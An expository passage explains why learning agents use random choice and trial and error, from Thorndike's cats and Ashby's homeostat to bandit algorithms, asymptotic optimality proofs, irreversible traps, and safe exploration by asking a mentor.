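His expected payoff is highest when *p* is 2/3, which gives 4/3. Choosing at random earns him more than any deterministic policy could, even though he has no opponent and knows everything about the road.

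The averaging argument fails here because the driver can't toss his coins in advance and remember the results. A single toss before he leaves home, to decide between always turning off and always driving on, would give him a payoff of at most 1. He needs a new toss at each exit so that he can do different things at two places he can't tell apart. One bit of memory would be much better than the coin, because if he could remember passing the first exit, he would always get home.

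Icard argues that this is a common problem, because every real agent receives far more information than it can store. He describes an agent that watches a series of coin tosses and has to guess whether the coin lands heads 99% or 90% of the time. The two possibilities are equally likely, and the agent can remember only its current guess. The best deterministic method is to guess 99% until the first tails and 90% from then on. This method is right about 68% of the time after 100 tosses, but after 500 it is hardly better than chance, because even the 99% coin has almost certainly landed tails by then.

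The best randomised method also switches to 90% when it sees tails, but each time it then sees heads, it has about a 3% chance of switching back. Switching back after every heads would be far too quick, since both coins usually land heads. Ideally the agent would wait for a run of about 30 heads, but it has no memory to count them. The 3% chance makes it wait about that long on average. This method is right about 77% of the time, however long the series.

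Some animals seem to use chance in this way. Icard describes an experiment by Armando Machado in which pigeons pecked a left or a right key and received more food the more evenly they produced all sequences of a certain length. The pigeons learned the best pattern for sequences of one peck, which is to alternate, and for sequences of two, which is left, left, right, right. For sequences of three, the shortest perfect pattern is eight pecks long, and none of the pigeons found it. Nearly all ended up pecking in a way that statistical tests could not distinguish from random choice. Random pecking gives a good result whether the pigeons lacked the memory to carry out the pattern or just failed to discover it.

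### Chance in a new situation

Random choice can slow an agent down in a new situation, so novelty alone is not a reason to use it. Suppose the cleaners have put down the new wax and the robot's wheels slip. Exactly one of its 20 speed settings gives enough grip, but it doesn't know which. If it tries them in order, it needs 10.5 attempts on average and never more than 20. If it picks from all 20 at random each time, it needs 20 on average.

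The coin becomes useful if we change the example in one of these ways:

- **The fixed order may match a pattern in the world.** If only the five fastest settings work and the robot starts with the slowest, it needs 16 attempts. Picking at random takes 4 on average, wherever the five settings are.
- **Something responds to the robot's predictable choices.** If a rival can predict the next setting and spoil it by wetting the floor, every attempt fails. A random choice that the rival can't predict will sometimes succeed.
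- **The robot can't remember what it has tried.** If every slip makes it restart with an empty memory, a fixed order means trying the slowest setting forever. Picking at random still takes 20 attempts on average.
- **Working out a better choice would take too long.** The robot might be able to calculate the right setting from the chemistry of the wax, but a few random attempts could be quicker. Trying the settings in order would be quicker still, unless one of the other conditions also applied.

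All of these can happen in familiar situations too. Two identical robots that meet in the same corridor every day for a year will still need a coin flip or different serial numbers on the last day.

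## How trial-and-error learning works and what it needs

A robot learns by trial and error when it tries its speed settings, in order or at random, until it finds one that lets it grip the waxed floor. It varies what it does, tests the result and keeps what works. The American psychologist Edward Thorndike studied this process in the 1890s by shutting hungry cats in wooden boxes with food outside. Depending on the box, a cat could open the door by clawing a loop, pressing a lever or turning a button.

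A cat new to the box clawed, bit and squeezed at everything until it happened to work the mechanism. It usually escaped sooner on later trials. One cat's first four escapes from a box took 160, 30, 90 and 60 seconds, and the last four of its 24 escapes took 8, 6, 6 and 7 seconds. In another box, Thorndike let the cat out whenever it licked itself. Cats learned this too, although licking has no natural connection to opening a door. After a while the lick shrank to a quick turn of the head and one or two movements of the tongue.

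In *Animal Intelligence*, Thorndike (1911) called the general principle the law of effect. If satisfaction closely follows a response to a situation, the response becomes more likely when the situation recurs, and if discomfort follows, it becomes less likely. He defined a satisfying state as one the animal does nothing to avoid and often acts to reach or preserve.

Thorndike held that an animal's nature determines exactly how it responds to each stimulus, so he did not think the trials were random. If an animal responds differently to the same situation on two occasions, the animal must have changed. In his view, a baby waves its legs for the same sort of reason that a chick pecks at a worm. The cat's first escape was an accident only in that the cat was not clawing the loop *because* the loop opened the door.

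Turing built much the same law into his child machine, but he also noticed how little a teacher can communicate through rewards and punishments alone. Each signal gives the pupil at most one bit of information. If the machine has to produce one particular string of 100 characters, using 26 letters and a space, there are 27^100 possibilities. Finding the right one can take 476 yes-or-no signals, even if every trial is as informative as possible. If the teacher rewards only the exact string, guessing takes around 27^100 attempts. Turing therefore wanted the teacher to have other ways to communicate, such as a symbolic language for giving orders.

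### The homeostat

In 1948, the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby built the homeostat, a machine that varied its behaviour until something worked. It had four units, each with a pivoted magnet on top. Each unit sent out a current proportional to how far its magnet had swung from the centre, and this current pushed on the other three magnets. Each connection had settings for the direction and strength of the push. With some combinations of settings, the magnets returned to the centre after a disturbance, but with others, each movement reinforced the next and the magnets swung further and further out.

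Ashby put some of these settings on a stepping switch in each unit. Each of the four switches had 25 positions, which gave 25^4 = 390,625 combinations. He copied the values for the positions from a printed table of random numbers. When a magnet swung about 45 degrees from the centre, a relay closed, and the unit's switch moved to a new position every two or three seconds until the magnet came back. The machine could not work out which position would help. It stopped changing positions once the magnets were stable.

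In one demonstration, Ashby reversed a connection in a stable unit, which made its magnet run away. The first new switch position happened to bring the magnet back. He reversed the connection again, and three positions failed before the fourth worked. He compared the homeostat with an automatic pilot whose connections to the ailerons, the flaps that control an aeroplane's roll, are reversed. The automatic pilot would make every roll worse until the plane crashed. A homeostat wired the same way would also make the roll worse at first, but would then change its own connections until it found some that levelled the plane.

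The homeostat was deterministic, because the positions of its magnets and switches fixed what it would do next. The random numbers were part of its wiring. Changes in its behaviour would have looked spontaneous to someone who watched only the magnets, but an observer could have predicted each one by watching the switches too. Ashby thought this could reconcile the view that organisms are strictly deterministic with the view that they change spontaneously.

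He also acknowledged the machine's weaknesses. Suppose each setting has a one in ten chance of suiting any given environment, and the machine tries ten settings per second. It needs one second on average to find a setting that suits one environment, but 10^19 seconds, or about 300 billion years, to find a single setting that suits all 20 of a set of environments. In *Ashby's mobile homeostat*, Battle put a simulated homeostat in a simulated robot and found that adding units made it slower.

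Ashby's remedy was to divide the system into parts that could adapt separately. If 20 independent parts each take a second to find a good setting and then keep it, the whole search takes 20 seconds, even if they adapt one after another. Trial and error can be fast when the agent can recognise and keep partial successes like these. It is slow when only complete success counts, as with the coconut robot that needed five correct steps in a row.

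### Blind variation

In 1960, the psychologist Donald Campbell described the loop as "blind variation and selective retention" and argued that creative thought and other ways of gaining knowledge depend on it. He called a search blind if nothing indicates beforehand which possibility will succeed. A blind search need not be random, since it can try every possibility in order. The homeostat's search was blind in this sense, although it was deterministic.

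Psychologists have argued about Campbell's theory ever since. In *Creative Thought as Blind Variation and Selective Retention*, Simonton suspects that this is partly because neither side defined blindness or creativity properly. He describes each idea by its initial probability of occurring to someone, its eventual usefulness, and how much the person already knows about that usefulness. The delivery robot's choice of speed is sighted if it picks the speed because it has worked on wax before, and blind if it picks the same speed with no information about whether it will work, even if the speed turns out to be perfect.

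Blindness is therefore a matter of degree, and trials can fall anywhere between pure luck and complete knowledge. Turing expected people to develop good child machines faster than evolution could, because an experimenter who traces the cause of a weakness can probably think of a change that will correct it. The experimenter still has to test the change, but knowing the cause reduces the number of tests needed.

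### Two lifts and three rules

The homeostat tried new settings only when its current ones failed to keep it stable. An agent that explores only after failure can miss a better option when its current one works well enough, so it needs a rule for when to explore. Statisticians study this as the bandit problem, named after slot machines ("one-armed bandits") whose chances of paying out are unknown.

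Suppose the delivery robot scores 1 if its lift arrives within 30 seconds and 0 if it is late. Lift A is on time on 30% of days and lift B on 70%, but the robot doesn't have these figures. It tries A on day 1, when A is on time, and B on day 2, when B is late. If it then always took the lift with the better average score, it would never take B again, because B's average would stay at 0 and A's would stay above 0 after its one success.

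Three well-known rules avoid this trap. In the formulas below, *m* is a lift's average score so far, *n* is the number of times the robot has taken it, and *t* is the number of days so far.

**Epsilon-greedy** usually takes the lift with the higher average, but sometimes picks a lift at random:

with probability 1 − ε, choose the lift with the highest *m*; with probability ε, choose any lift at random.

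With ε = 0.2, the robot can do this by rolling a ten-sided die. It takes A on a 1, B on a 2, and the lift with the higher average on any other roll.

**Upper confidence bound** gives each lift a bonus for being unfamiliar, and takes the one with the highest total:

*m* + √(2 ln *t* / *n*).

The bonus shrinks when the robot takes that lift and slowly grows when it does not.

**Thompson sampling** keeps a probability distribution for each lift's long-run success rate. If a lift has been prompt *s* times and late *f* times, and all rates seemed equally likely at the start, the probability density of a rate *x* is proportional to

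*x*^*s* × (1 − *x*)^*f*.

The robot draws one rate at random from each lift's distribution and takes the lift with the higher number.

Now suppose A is late every day from day 3 to day 8, while B is prompt every day from day 4. The table shows how a robot might play under each rule, with made-up die rolls and random draws.

| Day | Epsilon-greedy: roll | Upper confidence bound: totals for A and B | Thompson sampling: draws for A and B |
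|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6, takes A, late | 2.18 and 1.18, takes A, late | 0.81 and 0.35, takes A, late |
| 4 | 9, takes A, late | 1.55 and 1.48, takes A, late | 0.42 and 0.57, takes B, prompt |
| 5 | 3, takes A, late | 1.29 and 1.67, takes B, prompt | 0.38 and 0.61, takes B, prompt |
| 6 | 2, takes B, prompt | 1.37 and 1.77, takes B, prompt | 0.29 and 0.74, takes B, prompt |
| 7 | 7, takes B, prompt | 1.43 and 1.76, takes B, prompt | 0.58 and 0.49, takes A, late |
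| 8 | 5, takes B, prompt | 1.47 and 1.74, takes B, prompt | 0.31 and 0.70, takes B, prompt |

The epsilon-greedy robot stays with A until it rolls a 2 on day 6. B then averages 1/2 and A averages 1/4, so the robot prefers B from day 7.

The upper-confidence robot switches to B on day 5 without relying on chance. It has taken A three times, with one success, so A's total is 0.33 + √(2 ln 4 / 3) = 1.29. It has taken B once, without success, so B's total is 0 + √(2 ln 4 / 1) = 1.67. B has the higher total despite its worse record because the robot has tried it less often.

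Under Thompson sampling, B has a 1 in 6 chance of getting the higher draw on day 3. By day 8, B has been prompt three times out of four and A once out of three, and B's chance has risen to 5 in 6. The robot explores less as its evidence improves.

Eight days are too few to rank the rules, but over a long period they differ greatly. With ε fixed at 0.2, the epsilon-greedy robot continues to take the worse lift about one day in ten, or 100,000 times in a million days. Peter Auer, Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi and Paul Fischer proved in 2002 that an upper-confidence agent takes the worse of two options at most

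8 ln *T* / Δ² + 1 + π²/3

times on average in *T* rounds, where Δ is the difference between their success rates. Here Δ is 0.4, so the robot takes the wrong lift at most about 695 times in a million days. Its regret, meaning how much worse it does than if it had always taken B, is at most about 278 prompt lifts, compared with about 40,000 for epsilon-greedy. Thompson sampling has a similar long-run guarantee, and epsilon-greedy can also do much better if ε shrinks over time.

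Like the earlier rule of taking the lift with the shorter average wait, the upper-confidence rule involves no chance, but it keeps returning to a lift that did badly at first. So trial and error does not require random choice, although randomness can protect an agent from an opponent who predicts its actions.

### Trials in bacteria and antibodies

Living things often use chance to produce trials. When a virus attacks a culture of bacteria, the liquid clears within hours as the bacteria die, but it often turns cloudy again as resistant bacteria multiply. Luria and Delbrück (1943), in *Mutations of Bacteria from Virus Sensitivity to Virus Resistance*, noted that the descendants of these resistant bacteria often stay resistant for many generations, even without the virus. The question was whether the virus causes bacteria to become resistant or only kills those that are not already resistant.

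The two explanations predict different patterns when bacteria grow in many small, separate cultures before the virus arrives. One bacterium produces 1,024 cells after ten rounds of division. If one of the first two cells mutates to become resistant, it leaves 512 resistant descendants, but a cell that mutates after the eighth round leaves only four. Mutations before the attack should therefore produce a few "jackpot" cultures with very many resistant cells and many cultures with few or none. If each cell instead had a small, independent chance of becoming resistant when it met the virus, the numbers should vary only modestly between cultures.

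Greenspan and Kukan (2024) report in *Historical Highlight* that, among separate cultures, the variance in the number of resistant bacteria, a measure of how widely the counts spread around their average, ranged from 40.8 to 3,498. As a check, Luria and Delbrück took ten samples from a single large culture in each of three experiments. The variances among these samples were only 15, 27 and 3.8, so the counting method could not explain the differences between cultures. Luria and Delbrück concluded that the resistant bacteria had mutated before exposure to the virus.

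This is good evidence that variation was blind when that strain faced that virus, and Luria and Delbrück did not claim the same of every case. About half of bacteria have a defence called CRISPR, which can store a piece of an invading virus's DNA and use it to recognise the virus later. Greenspan and Kukan point out that the strain in the experiment happened to lack a working version. *Luria-Delbruck, revisited* (2017) argues that the data favour earlier mutation over a purely acquired response but cannot exclude a mixture of the two.

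Bacteria can also change how often they mutate. *What is mutation?*, a 2019 review, describes how starvation and other stresses raise mutation rates, and argues that such regulation may be the rule in organisms from bacteria to humans. The homeostat similarly changed its settings only when its magnets had swung too far. In both cases, making more trials when conditions are bad can help, even though the system can't predict which trial will succeed.

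The immune system uses trial and error inside one body. B cells, the white blood cells that make antibodies, build their receptors by joining gene segments at random. One part of the receptor uses one segment from each of three groups, which in people have roughly 40, 23 and 6 usable segments, so there are about 5,520 combinations. The other part has about 320 combinations, which makes nearly 1.8 million possible pairs. Cells also add and remove bits of DNA at random where the segments join, which raises the number of possible receptors above 10^11.

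When an immune cell's receptor binds to something foreign, the cell can multiply. The receptor genes in the copies then mutate about a million times faster than ordinary genes, and the cells that bind best tend to survive. Some remain as memory cells, which is why the response to a second infection is usually faster.

In 1969, Gordon Ada and Pauline Byrt tested whether suitable receptors exist before the body meets an invader. They exposed mouse cells to a highly radioactive bacterial protein, so any cell that already had a matching receptor would bind the protein and die. They then transferred the surviving cells to mice whose own immune cells had been destroyed by radiation. These mice could not make antibodies to that protein but still responded to a different one. The cells needed for the response had therefore existed before the exposure, just as the resistant bacteria had.

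Antibodies can bind to synthetic chemicals that none of the animal's ancestors encountered. The animal's genes contain segments and a way to join them, not a list of these chemicals.

### What the loop takes for granted

Trial and error needs a set of actions, a signal of success, some memory, and situations similar enough for lessons to carry over.

An agent can learn by trial and error only what it manages to do at least once. One of Thorndike's boxes had a thumb latch that fell back into place unless the cat also pushed the door with some force. Five of the eight cats that tried it failed.

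The signal has to arrive soon enough to be linked to the right action. Thorndike thought a cat would quickly learn to turn a button if the door opened one second later, but would almost certainly never learn if it opened 500 seconds later, because by then the cat would have done many other things. Without any signal, an agent may not learn even from serious harm. In 1949, doctors described a seven-year-old girl who could not feel pain. She had broken her arm without complaining, and several times her mother smelled burning and found her leaning against a hot stove.

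An agent's memory limits how much it can keep of what it learns. When Ashby moved the homeostat from one environment to another and back, it usually had to search again, because its new settings had replaced the old ones. The lift rules require the robot to remember only two numbers for each lift, but that is enough so it doesn't have to start over every morning.

Similarity to past situations is the hardest requirement to guarantee in a new one. Thorndike's cats tended to claw at things in a new box if clawing had opened earlier ones. This helped when the new box had a loop to claw, but was useless when the cat had to lick itself to get out. If someone secretly tossed a coin every night to decide whether to swap lifts A and B, the robot's records would be useless too. Each door would be equally likely to lead to the good lift, so every rule would find a prompt lift on 50% of days on average.

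### Whether trial and error only selects what is already there

In 2006, Melkikh argued in *Can an Organism Adapt Itself to Unforeseen Circumstances?* that these requirements make real learning impossible. He distinguished "weak" learning, in which an organism already has information about an object before meeting it, from "strong" learning, in which it has none. He claimed to prove that neither organisms nor machines can learn in the strong sense, and concluded that all human and animal behaviour programs are innate.

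His model of an organism has a memory, a fixed set of internal objects that work like the words of a language, and a fixed set of operations on those objects. A receptor compares the objects with whatever the organism perceives. The operations drive the organism's actions, and each action serves one task from a fixed list.

Melkikh argues that an organism acquires no new task when it sees something unfamiliar. If the thing matches no internal object, no operation applies to it, so the organism does nothing. If it partly matches an object, the organism treats it as that object and carries out an existing operation. Trial and error does not help, in his view, because an organism that has an operation for dealing with an unfamiliar thing must already have recognised it in some way, and is only choosing among its innate programs.

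Melkikh's argument depends on the premise that combining old objects cannot produce new ones. He reasons that a combination would not be independent of its parts. That is true, but a thing can be new without being independent. Every English sentence depends on the same 26 letters, and every computer program depends on a small set of basic instructions, but those instructions still allow programs that nobody has written yet.

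Suppose an animal has 20 basic movements and can perform any sequence of ten, which allows 20^10, or about 10 trillion, sequences. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs, which can store about 6 billion bits, too few for even one bit per sequence. If "innate" means that the genome specifies each sequence separately, most of these sequences are not innate. If it means only that the animal can build them from innate parts, they all are, but then the word places almost no limit on what the animal can learn. The word "predefined" was ambiguous in the same way in Roli and colleagues' argument about new uses of objects.

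Melkikh defines knowledge as objects, operations and the outcomes of those operations, but his proof that an organism cannot update its knowledge considers only the objects and operations, which his model holds fixed by definition. The model also has a memory, so it can record that a particular action worked in a particular situation. For example, a cat born able to lick itself can still learn that licking opens a particular box.

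The claim that an organism does nothing when it fails to recognise something is also an assumption, not a result. A designer can add the rule "if nothing matches, try something and see whether it helps". The homeostat followed a rule like this, because its relay responded to the swing of a magnet whatever had caused it. Melkikh's own description of how organisms behave under uncertainty includes a procedure for choosing a program at random.

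He could reply that the organism already had "nothing matches" as a category, so this is still weak learning. That is a fair use of his definition, and he is right that no agent can learn without any starting assumptions. It needs at least some actions to try and a signal of success. But an agent can have general information about how to try things and none about the particular thing in front of it, and the question in his paper's title is about unforeseen circumstances, not learning from nothing.

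### Learning without trying everything

More knowledge at the start also means fewer trials. Suppose the delivery robot has to find the fastest of its 20 speed settings at which its wheels still grip the floor. It starts with the knowledge that the slowest setting grips and that, on any floor, if the wheels slip at one setting, they also slip at every faster one. If it slips at setting 11, it can rule out settings 12 to 20 without trying them. By testing near the middle of the remaining range each time, it can find the answer in at most five tests.

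Vanessa Kosoy, who researches the mathematical theory of learning agents, argues that reinforcement learning does not have to be pure trial and error. Her example is posterior sampling, which extends Thompson sampling to an agent with a model of its whole environment. The agent assigns a probability to each hypothesis about its environment. From time to time, it picks a hypothesis at random according to these probabilities and follows the policy that would be best if that hypothesis were true. If the agent already knows that an action is a bad idea, it doesn't need to try it.

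Suppose the robot assigns a probability of 0.6 to lift A being faster and 0.4 to lift B being faster. Under both hypotheses, carrying a parcel up the stairs takes ten minutes. The robot will sometimes take A and sometimes B, but it will never take the stairs. An upper-confidence rule that treated the stairs as a third option with no history would try them at least once.

The robot's model may itself depend on earlier trial and error. *The Principle of Blind Variation* follows Campbell in proposing that all knowledge comes from earlier blind trials, so that even an informed guess depends on past mistakes. Kosoy similarly suggests that evolution passes knowledge to humanity, which passes it to each person. This may be true as history, but it is hard to test, because when knowledge has no obvious trial behind it, one can always suppose there was an earlier one. Even if it is true, the present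 agent doesn't necessarily have to repeat the trials. A person can learn from a label that a liquid is poisonous, and a designer can give a robot the same information.

The protection depends on how good the model is. In the same discussion, a critic objected that an agent using posterior sampling might give a 5% probability to the hypothesis that a disastrous action is beneficial. Each time the agent picked a hypothesis, it would have a 5% chance of picking that one and taking the action. Kosoy replied that the agent would presumably reject the hypothesis first, because its other actions would provide evidence against it. That works if safer actions do provide such evidence, and if the agent doesn't pick the wrong hypothesis before it has enough.

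## When a trial cannot be undone

Kosoy's reply assumes that the agent survives long enough to gather its evidence. A cat that claws the wrong part of a box can try another part, and a robot that takes the slower lift loses a minute. But other mistakes end the learning. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) point out in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* that a self-driving car cannot make up for a crash by driving superbly afterwards.

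A trap is a state in which nothing an agent does can recover the value it has lost. A trap doesn't have to destroy the agent. If the delivery robot rides a goods lift down to a basement and cannot get back up, it may still deliver a few parcels there every day, but it will never make up for the deliveries it misses upstairs.

### The proof with two doors

The robot choosing between two unmarked doors faced a trap. One door leads to the offices and the other to stairs that wreck the robot, and the two buildings it might be in have these doors on opposite sides. Suppose the robot has *T* days and earns 1 for each day it works in the offices and 0 for any other day. Let *p* be the probability that it goes through the left door first, and *q* the probability that it goes through the right door first. These add up to at most 1, and to less than 1 if the robot might never go through either door.

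The robot sees the same things in both buildings until it goes through a door, so *p* and *q* are the same in both. If the offices are on the left, the robot earns at most *pT* on average, while a robot that knew the building would earn *T*. The same reasoning applies on the right, so

regret with the offices on the left ≥ (1 − *p*)*T*

regret with the offices on the right ≥ (1 − *q*)*T*.

The two regrets add up to at least (2 − *p* − *q*)*T*, which is at least *T*. So the robot's expected regret is *T*/2 or more in at least one building.

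Over 1,000 days, a robot that always goes left loses nothing in one building and 1,000 days' reward in the other. A robot that tosses a fair coin loses 500 days' reward on average in each, and no policy has a better worst case. Random choice halves the worst-case loss, as it did against the sequences that defeat every predictor, but experience never reduces the other half. Over a million days, the upper-confidence robot loses at most about 278 prompt lifts when choosing between two ordinary lifts, while the coin-tossing robot loses 500,000 days' reward on average when choosing between the two doors. The proof holds however much computing power the robot has, so a cleverer algorithm would not help.

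Plaut and colleagues call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem. Most learning theory assumes that this problem does not arise. Some theorists let the agent start again after each attempt, and others assume that it can always get from any state to any other. Another approach is to compare the agent only with the best it could still do from its current state. By that standard, a robot wrecked by a fall down the stairs counts as performing perfectly, because nothing it could do now would earn more reward.

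### Guarantees that ignore past losses

The main results about agents that may face any computable environment use this last, forgiving standard. In *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) measured a policy's value at any moment by its later rewards, giving distant rewards less weight and scaling the value to lie between 0 and 1. An agent's shortfall is the difference between the best value still available and its own value. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if its shortfall goes to zero in every environment in a given class, and weakly asymptotically optimal if its average shortfall over time does. Lattimore and Hutter acknowledged that an agent stuck in a "hell" state would count as optimal.

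They proved that no deterministic policy is strongly optimal for all deterministic computable environments if the discounting is computable. Their argument can be adapted to the delivery robot. Suppose each day's reward counts for 90% as much as the previous day's. The lift gives a reward of 0.5 every day and the stairs give nothing, so the robot loses 0.5 × (1 − 0.9³), or about 0.14, by taking the stairs three days in a row. If it kept repeating these three-day runs forever, its shortfall would keep returning to 0.14. A strongly optimal robot must therefore reach a day after which it never takes the stairs three days in a row.

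A second building could be identical up to that day, except that spending three consecutive days on the stairs after that unlocks a reward of 1 every day from then on. Heading for the stairs there is worth 0.9³ = 0.729, but the robot never does it and gets at most 0.5.

Random choice avoids this problem. Suppose that on day *t* the robot takes the stairs with probability 1/∛*t*. This probability is 10% by day 1,000 and keeps falling towards zero, so the shortfall does too. The chance of three days in a row is about 1/*t*, and these chances add up to infinity, so the robot will make such runs infinitely often. There is then no last run for a designer to build the second building around. The robot has to make a fresh random choice every morning, because if it committed to a whole run in advance, its shortfall would jump to 0.14 each time it started one.

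Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, designed an agent called Inq that explores in this way with runs of every length. Inq is more likely to explore the more it expects to learn. Because it starts with a finite amount of uncertainty, it can learn only a finite amount, so its probability of exploring goes to zero. Cohen and colleagues proved that Inq is strongly optimal in every computable environment, including those that involve chance, as long as it does not become more and more far-sighted as it ages. Randomised exploration therefore changes what an agent can attain.

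Lattimore and Hutter showed that no computable deterministic policy can be even weakly optimal. They did this by building an environment that rewards only actions the policy does not choose. Cohen and colleagues note that a small change extends the result to randomised policies.

| Guarantee | Agent | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Shortfall goes to zero | Inq | random choice, a bounded horizon, and unlimited computing if any computable environment is possible |
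| Expected shortfall goes to zero | Thompson sampling | a list of hypotheses that includes the true environment |
| Average shortfall over time goes to zero | Lattimore and Hutter's explorer | a deterministic computable environment, later rewards that lose a fixed percentage of their weight at each step, and unlimited computing |
| Average regret goes to zero | Thompson sampling | the true environment on the list, recoverable mistakes, and a horizon that grows slowly |

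Lattimore and Hutter's exploring agent acts on the first hypothesis on its list that fits the data. At step *k* it has a 1/*k* chance of starting a burst of random actions that lasts about log *k* steps. It could replace the random numbers with a fixed sequence that has no pattern an algorithm could detect. Weak optimality in deterministic environments therefore does not strictly require chance, but it does depend on how far ahead the agent looks. Lattimore and Hutter prove that no deterministic policy is even weakly optimal under a form of discounting that makes the agent's horizon grow in proportion to its age.

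*Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) gives the results for Thompson sampling. The agent keeps each hypothesis it picks for its whole horizon. This commits it to each test, like the robot that plans three days on the stairs in advance, so it is not strongly optimal.

Only the last guarantee in the table includes the agent's early losses, and it depends on an assumption that Leike and colleagues call recoverability. Recoverability, which the building with two doors lacks, means that an agent that behaves as badly as possible for a long time and then switches to the best policy can do almost as well from then on as if it had followed the best policy throughout.

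An agent that considers a narrower set of hypotheses may not need to act randomly, but it can still make a mistake it cannot undo. *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal* (2012) proves that agents that act on the most favourable hypothesis are asymptotically optimal when the set of possible environments is finite or compact (roughly, when a finite number of environments can approximate the whole set). Such an agent, faced with the two doors, would pick one and walk through it as though the offices were on the other side.

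### Why a thorough explorer comes to harm

Leike and colleagues warned that an asymptotically optimal agent has to explore every trap in case one contains treasure. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020), Cohen, Catt and Hutter proved that an agent that explores this much is eventually destroyed or incapacitated with probability 1.

Suppose the delivery robot often passes an open lift shaft, and each time it drives in, it has a 1% chance of being destroyed. Suppose it has driven in 20 times and will never do so again. There is a computable environment that behaves exactly like the real one so far, but in which the 21st attempt brings the highest possible reward forever. The robot is supposed to become optimal in that environment too, and it can't tell the two apart. So it has to drive in again, and the same argument applies after any number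 of further attempts.

Cohen and colleagues proved this for every computable course of action, of any length, and every situation that an algorithm can recognise and that keeps recurring. The rest is arithmetic. If each attempt has at least a probability *ε* of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving *n* attempts is at most

(1 − *ε*)^*n*.

For the robot, that is 37% after 100 attempts and 0.004% after 1,000.

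The robot can escape destruction only if it runs out of opportunities to destroy itself, for example because someone bolts it to the floor. This is what Cohen and colleagues mean by "incapacitated". The word would be odd for a chess program, which never had a way to destroy itself, but it fits a person or an autopilot, since either would have lost most of its abilities if it could no longer do anything fatal.

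The theorem assumes that no course of action in the real environment brings near-maximal reward forever, because otherwise the agent could stop exploring. The asymptotically optimal agents known in 2020 would come to harm even without this assumption. The theorem also assumes that the agent cannot rule out any computable environment in advance. For weakly optimal agents, Cohen and colleagues proved a slightly weaker version, which covers opportunities that keep making up a fixed share of the agent's time.

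The theorem does not establish when the disaster will happen, and a robot might wear out first. It also does not apply to every agent that learns by trial and error. As a child, one of the three authors wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tried it, though it bothered him that he might be missing something wonderful. An agent that avoids such risks gives up asymptotic optimality but may live longer.

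AIXI, the idealised agent that weights all computable environments, can reason in this way. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a smaller Bayesian agent that has two actions. The first always gives a reward of 0.5. The second gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, though that step may never come. At the start there is a one in four chance that the second action already works, so trying it once raises the agent's expected value from 0.5 to 0.5875. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability that it will never work rises to about 99%. Another try is then worth less than 0.46, so the agent stops. It may miss a large reward by stopping, but the decision is justified if its starting probabilities were sensible.

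### Asking someone who knows

An agent can ask for help instead of trying an action it may not be able to undo. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) studied an agent with a mentor who will show it the right action whenever it asks. The aim is to avoid catastrophe about as reliably as the mentor while asking less and less often.

Their first result was negative. If the mentor's choices can follow any pattern at all, an agent that asks ever more rarely is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even when the mentor would never cause one. The agent can succeed if it knows a family of policies that includes the mentor's and is simple enough to learn. It also needs similar situations to call for similar actions. If *x* and *x*′ are two situations, using the mentor's action for *x*′ in *x* may change the chance of avoiding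 catastrophe by at most

*L* × (the distance between *x* and *x*′),

where *L* is a constant.

The 2025 paper by Plaut and colleagues extended this from avoiding catastrophe to earning reward in environments with traps. Their agent first predicts what the mentor would do. It then looks for the most similar earlier situation in which it asked and the mentor took that action. If the two situations are close enough, the agent goes ahead, and otherwise it asks. Over *T* steps, both its regret and its number of questions grow roughly as

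*T*^((2*n* + 1)/(2*n* + 2)),

where *n* is the number of measurements that describe a situation.

With one measurement and a million steps, this comes to about 3% of the steps, ignoring constant factors. With ten measurements it is 53%, and getting it down to 1% would take 10^44 steps. Plaut and colleagues accept that the bounds are weak when *n* is large and that the method isn't ready for practical use. They suggest that giving the agent a set of examples at the start could improve the bounds considerably.

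The agent must also recognize when a situation is unfamiliar, which is hardest when the situation differs in a way the agent does not model. If the delivery robot's measurements leave out the floor's surface, it cannot distinguish a freshly waxed corridor from the one it drove down yesterday, so it will not ask for help.

In these two papers the agent aims to match its mentor, but an agent can sometimes do better. Kosoy proved in 2019 that, with a finite number of states and hypotheses, an agent can approach the best possible reward if its mentor never acts unsafely and has some chance of taking the best action. Cohen and colleagues' agent Mentee, from the paper on curiosity, can work in any computable environment. It hands control to its mentor more often when it expects to learn more from doing so, and in the long run it does at least as well as the mentor.

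Cohen and colleagues tested Mentee on a grid of 100 squares, each with a one in five chance of holding a trap that took away 30 points per step forever. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise wandered at random. Mentee handed control to the mentor on about 7% of steps and scored higher than the mentor, Inq and two other explorers. Its exploration is as safe as the mentor's behavior, but they do not guarantee its safety overall, since it could still walk into a trap while acting on a mistaken belief.

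*A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) bounds the regret of an agent that can buy answers from an expert. The part of the bound that comes from estimating the risk after a purchase depends on how many answers the agent buys, not on the number of rounds.

*Certified Predictive Value-of-Advice Gating for Cost-Aware Language-Model Guidance in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes that a learner should consult a language model only if a cautious estimate of the advice's value covers its price. In a simplified setting where the same situation recurs, one question reduces expected regret, after paying for it, by at least

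*η* × *m* × (*g* − *ε*) − *c*.

*η* is the chance of getting good advice, *m* the number of times the agent will use it, *g* the expected loss without it, *ε* the most the agent could still lose by following it, and *c* the loss from asking. At the two doors, a robot with 1,000 days ahead of it expects to lose 500 by tossing a coin. If it has an 80% chance of getting a reliable answer, uses the answer once and loses 1 by asking, then asking is worth 0.8 × 500 − 1 = 399. But the robot can calculate this only if it already knows that a wrong door would be fatal. The rule also does not bound regret over the agent's whole life, because an early question can change what the agent learns later.

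A robot that asks for help can use its mentor's knowledge of which actions are safe. Someone had to acquire that knowledge, perhaps by seeing an earlier robot fall down the stairs and break.

### Trying it in a model first

The robot could also make its mistakes in a simulation, where a fall does no damage. Cohen and colleagues list this among the existing approaches to safe exploration and give self-driving cars as the example. It works well if the danger follows from things the designer already knows. A simulator that includes the robot's weight and the slope of the stairs can show that the robot would tip over, even if no robot has ever gone down them.

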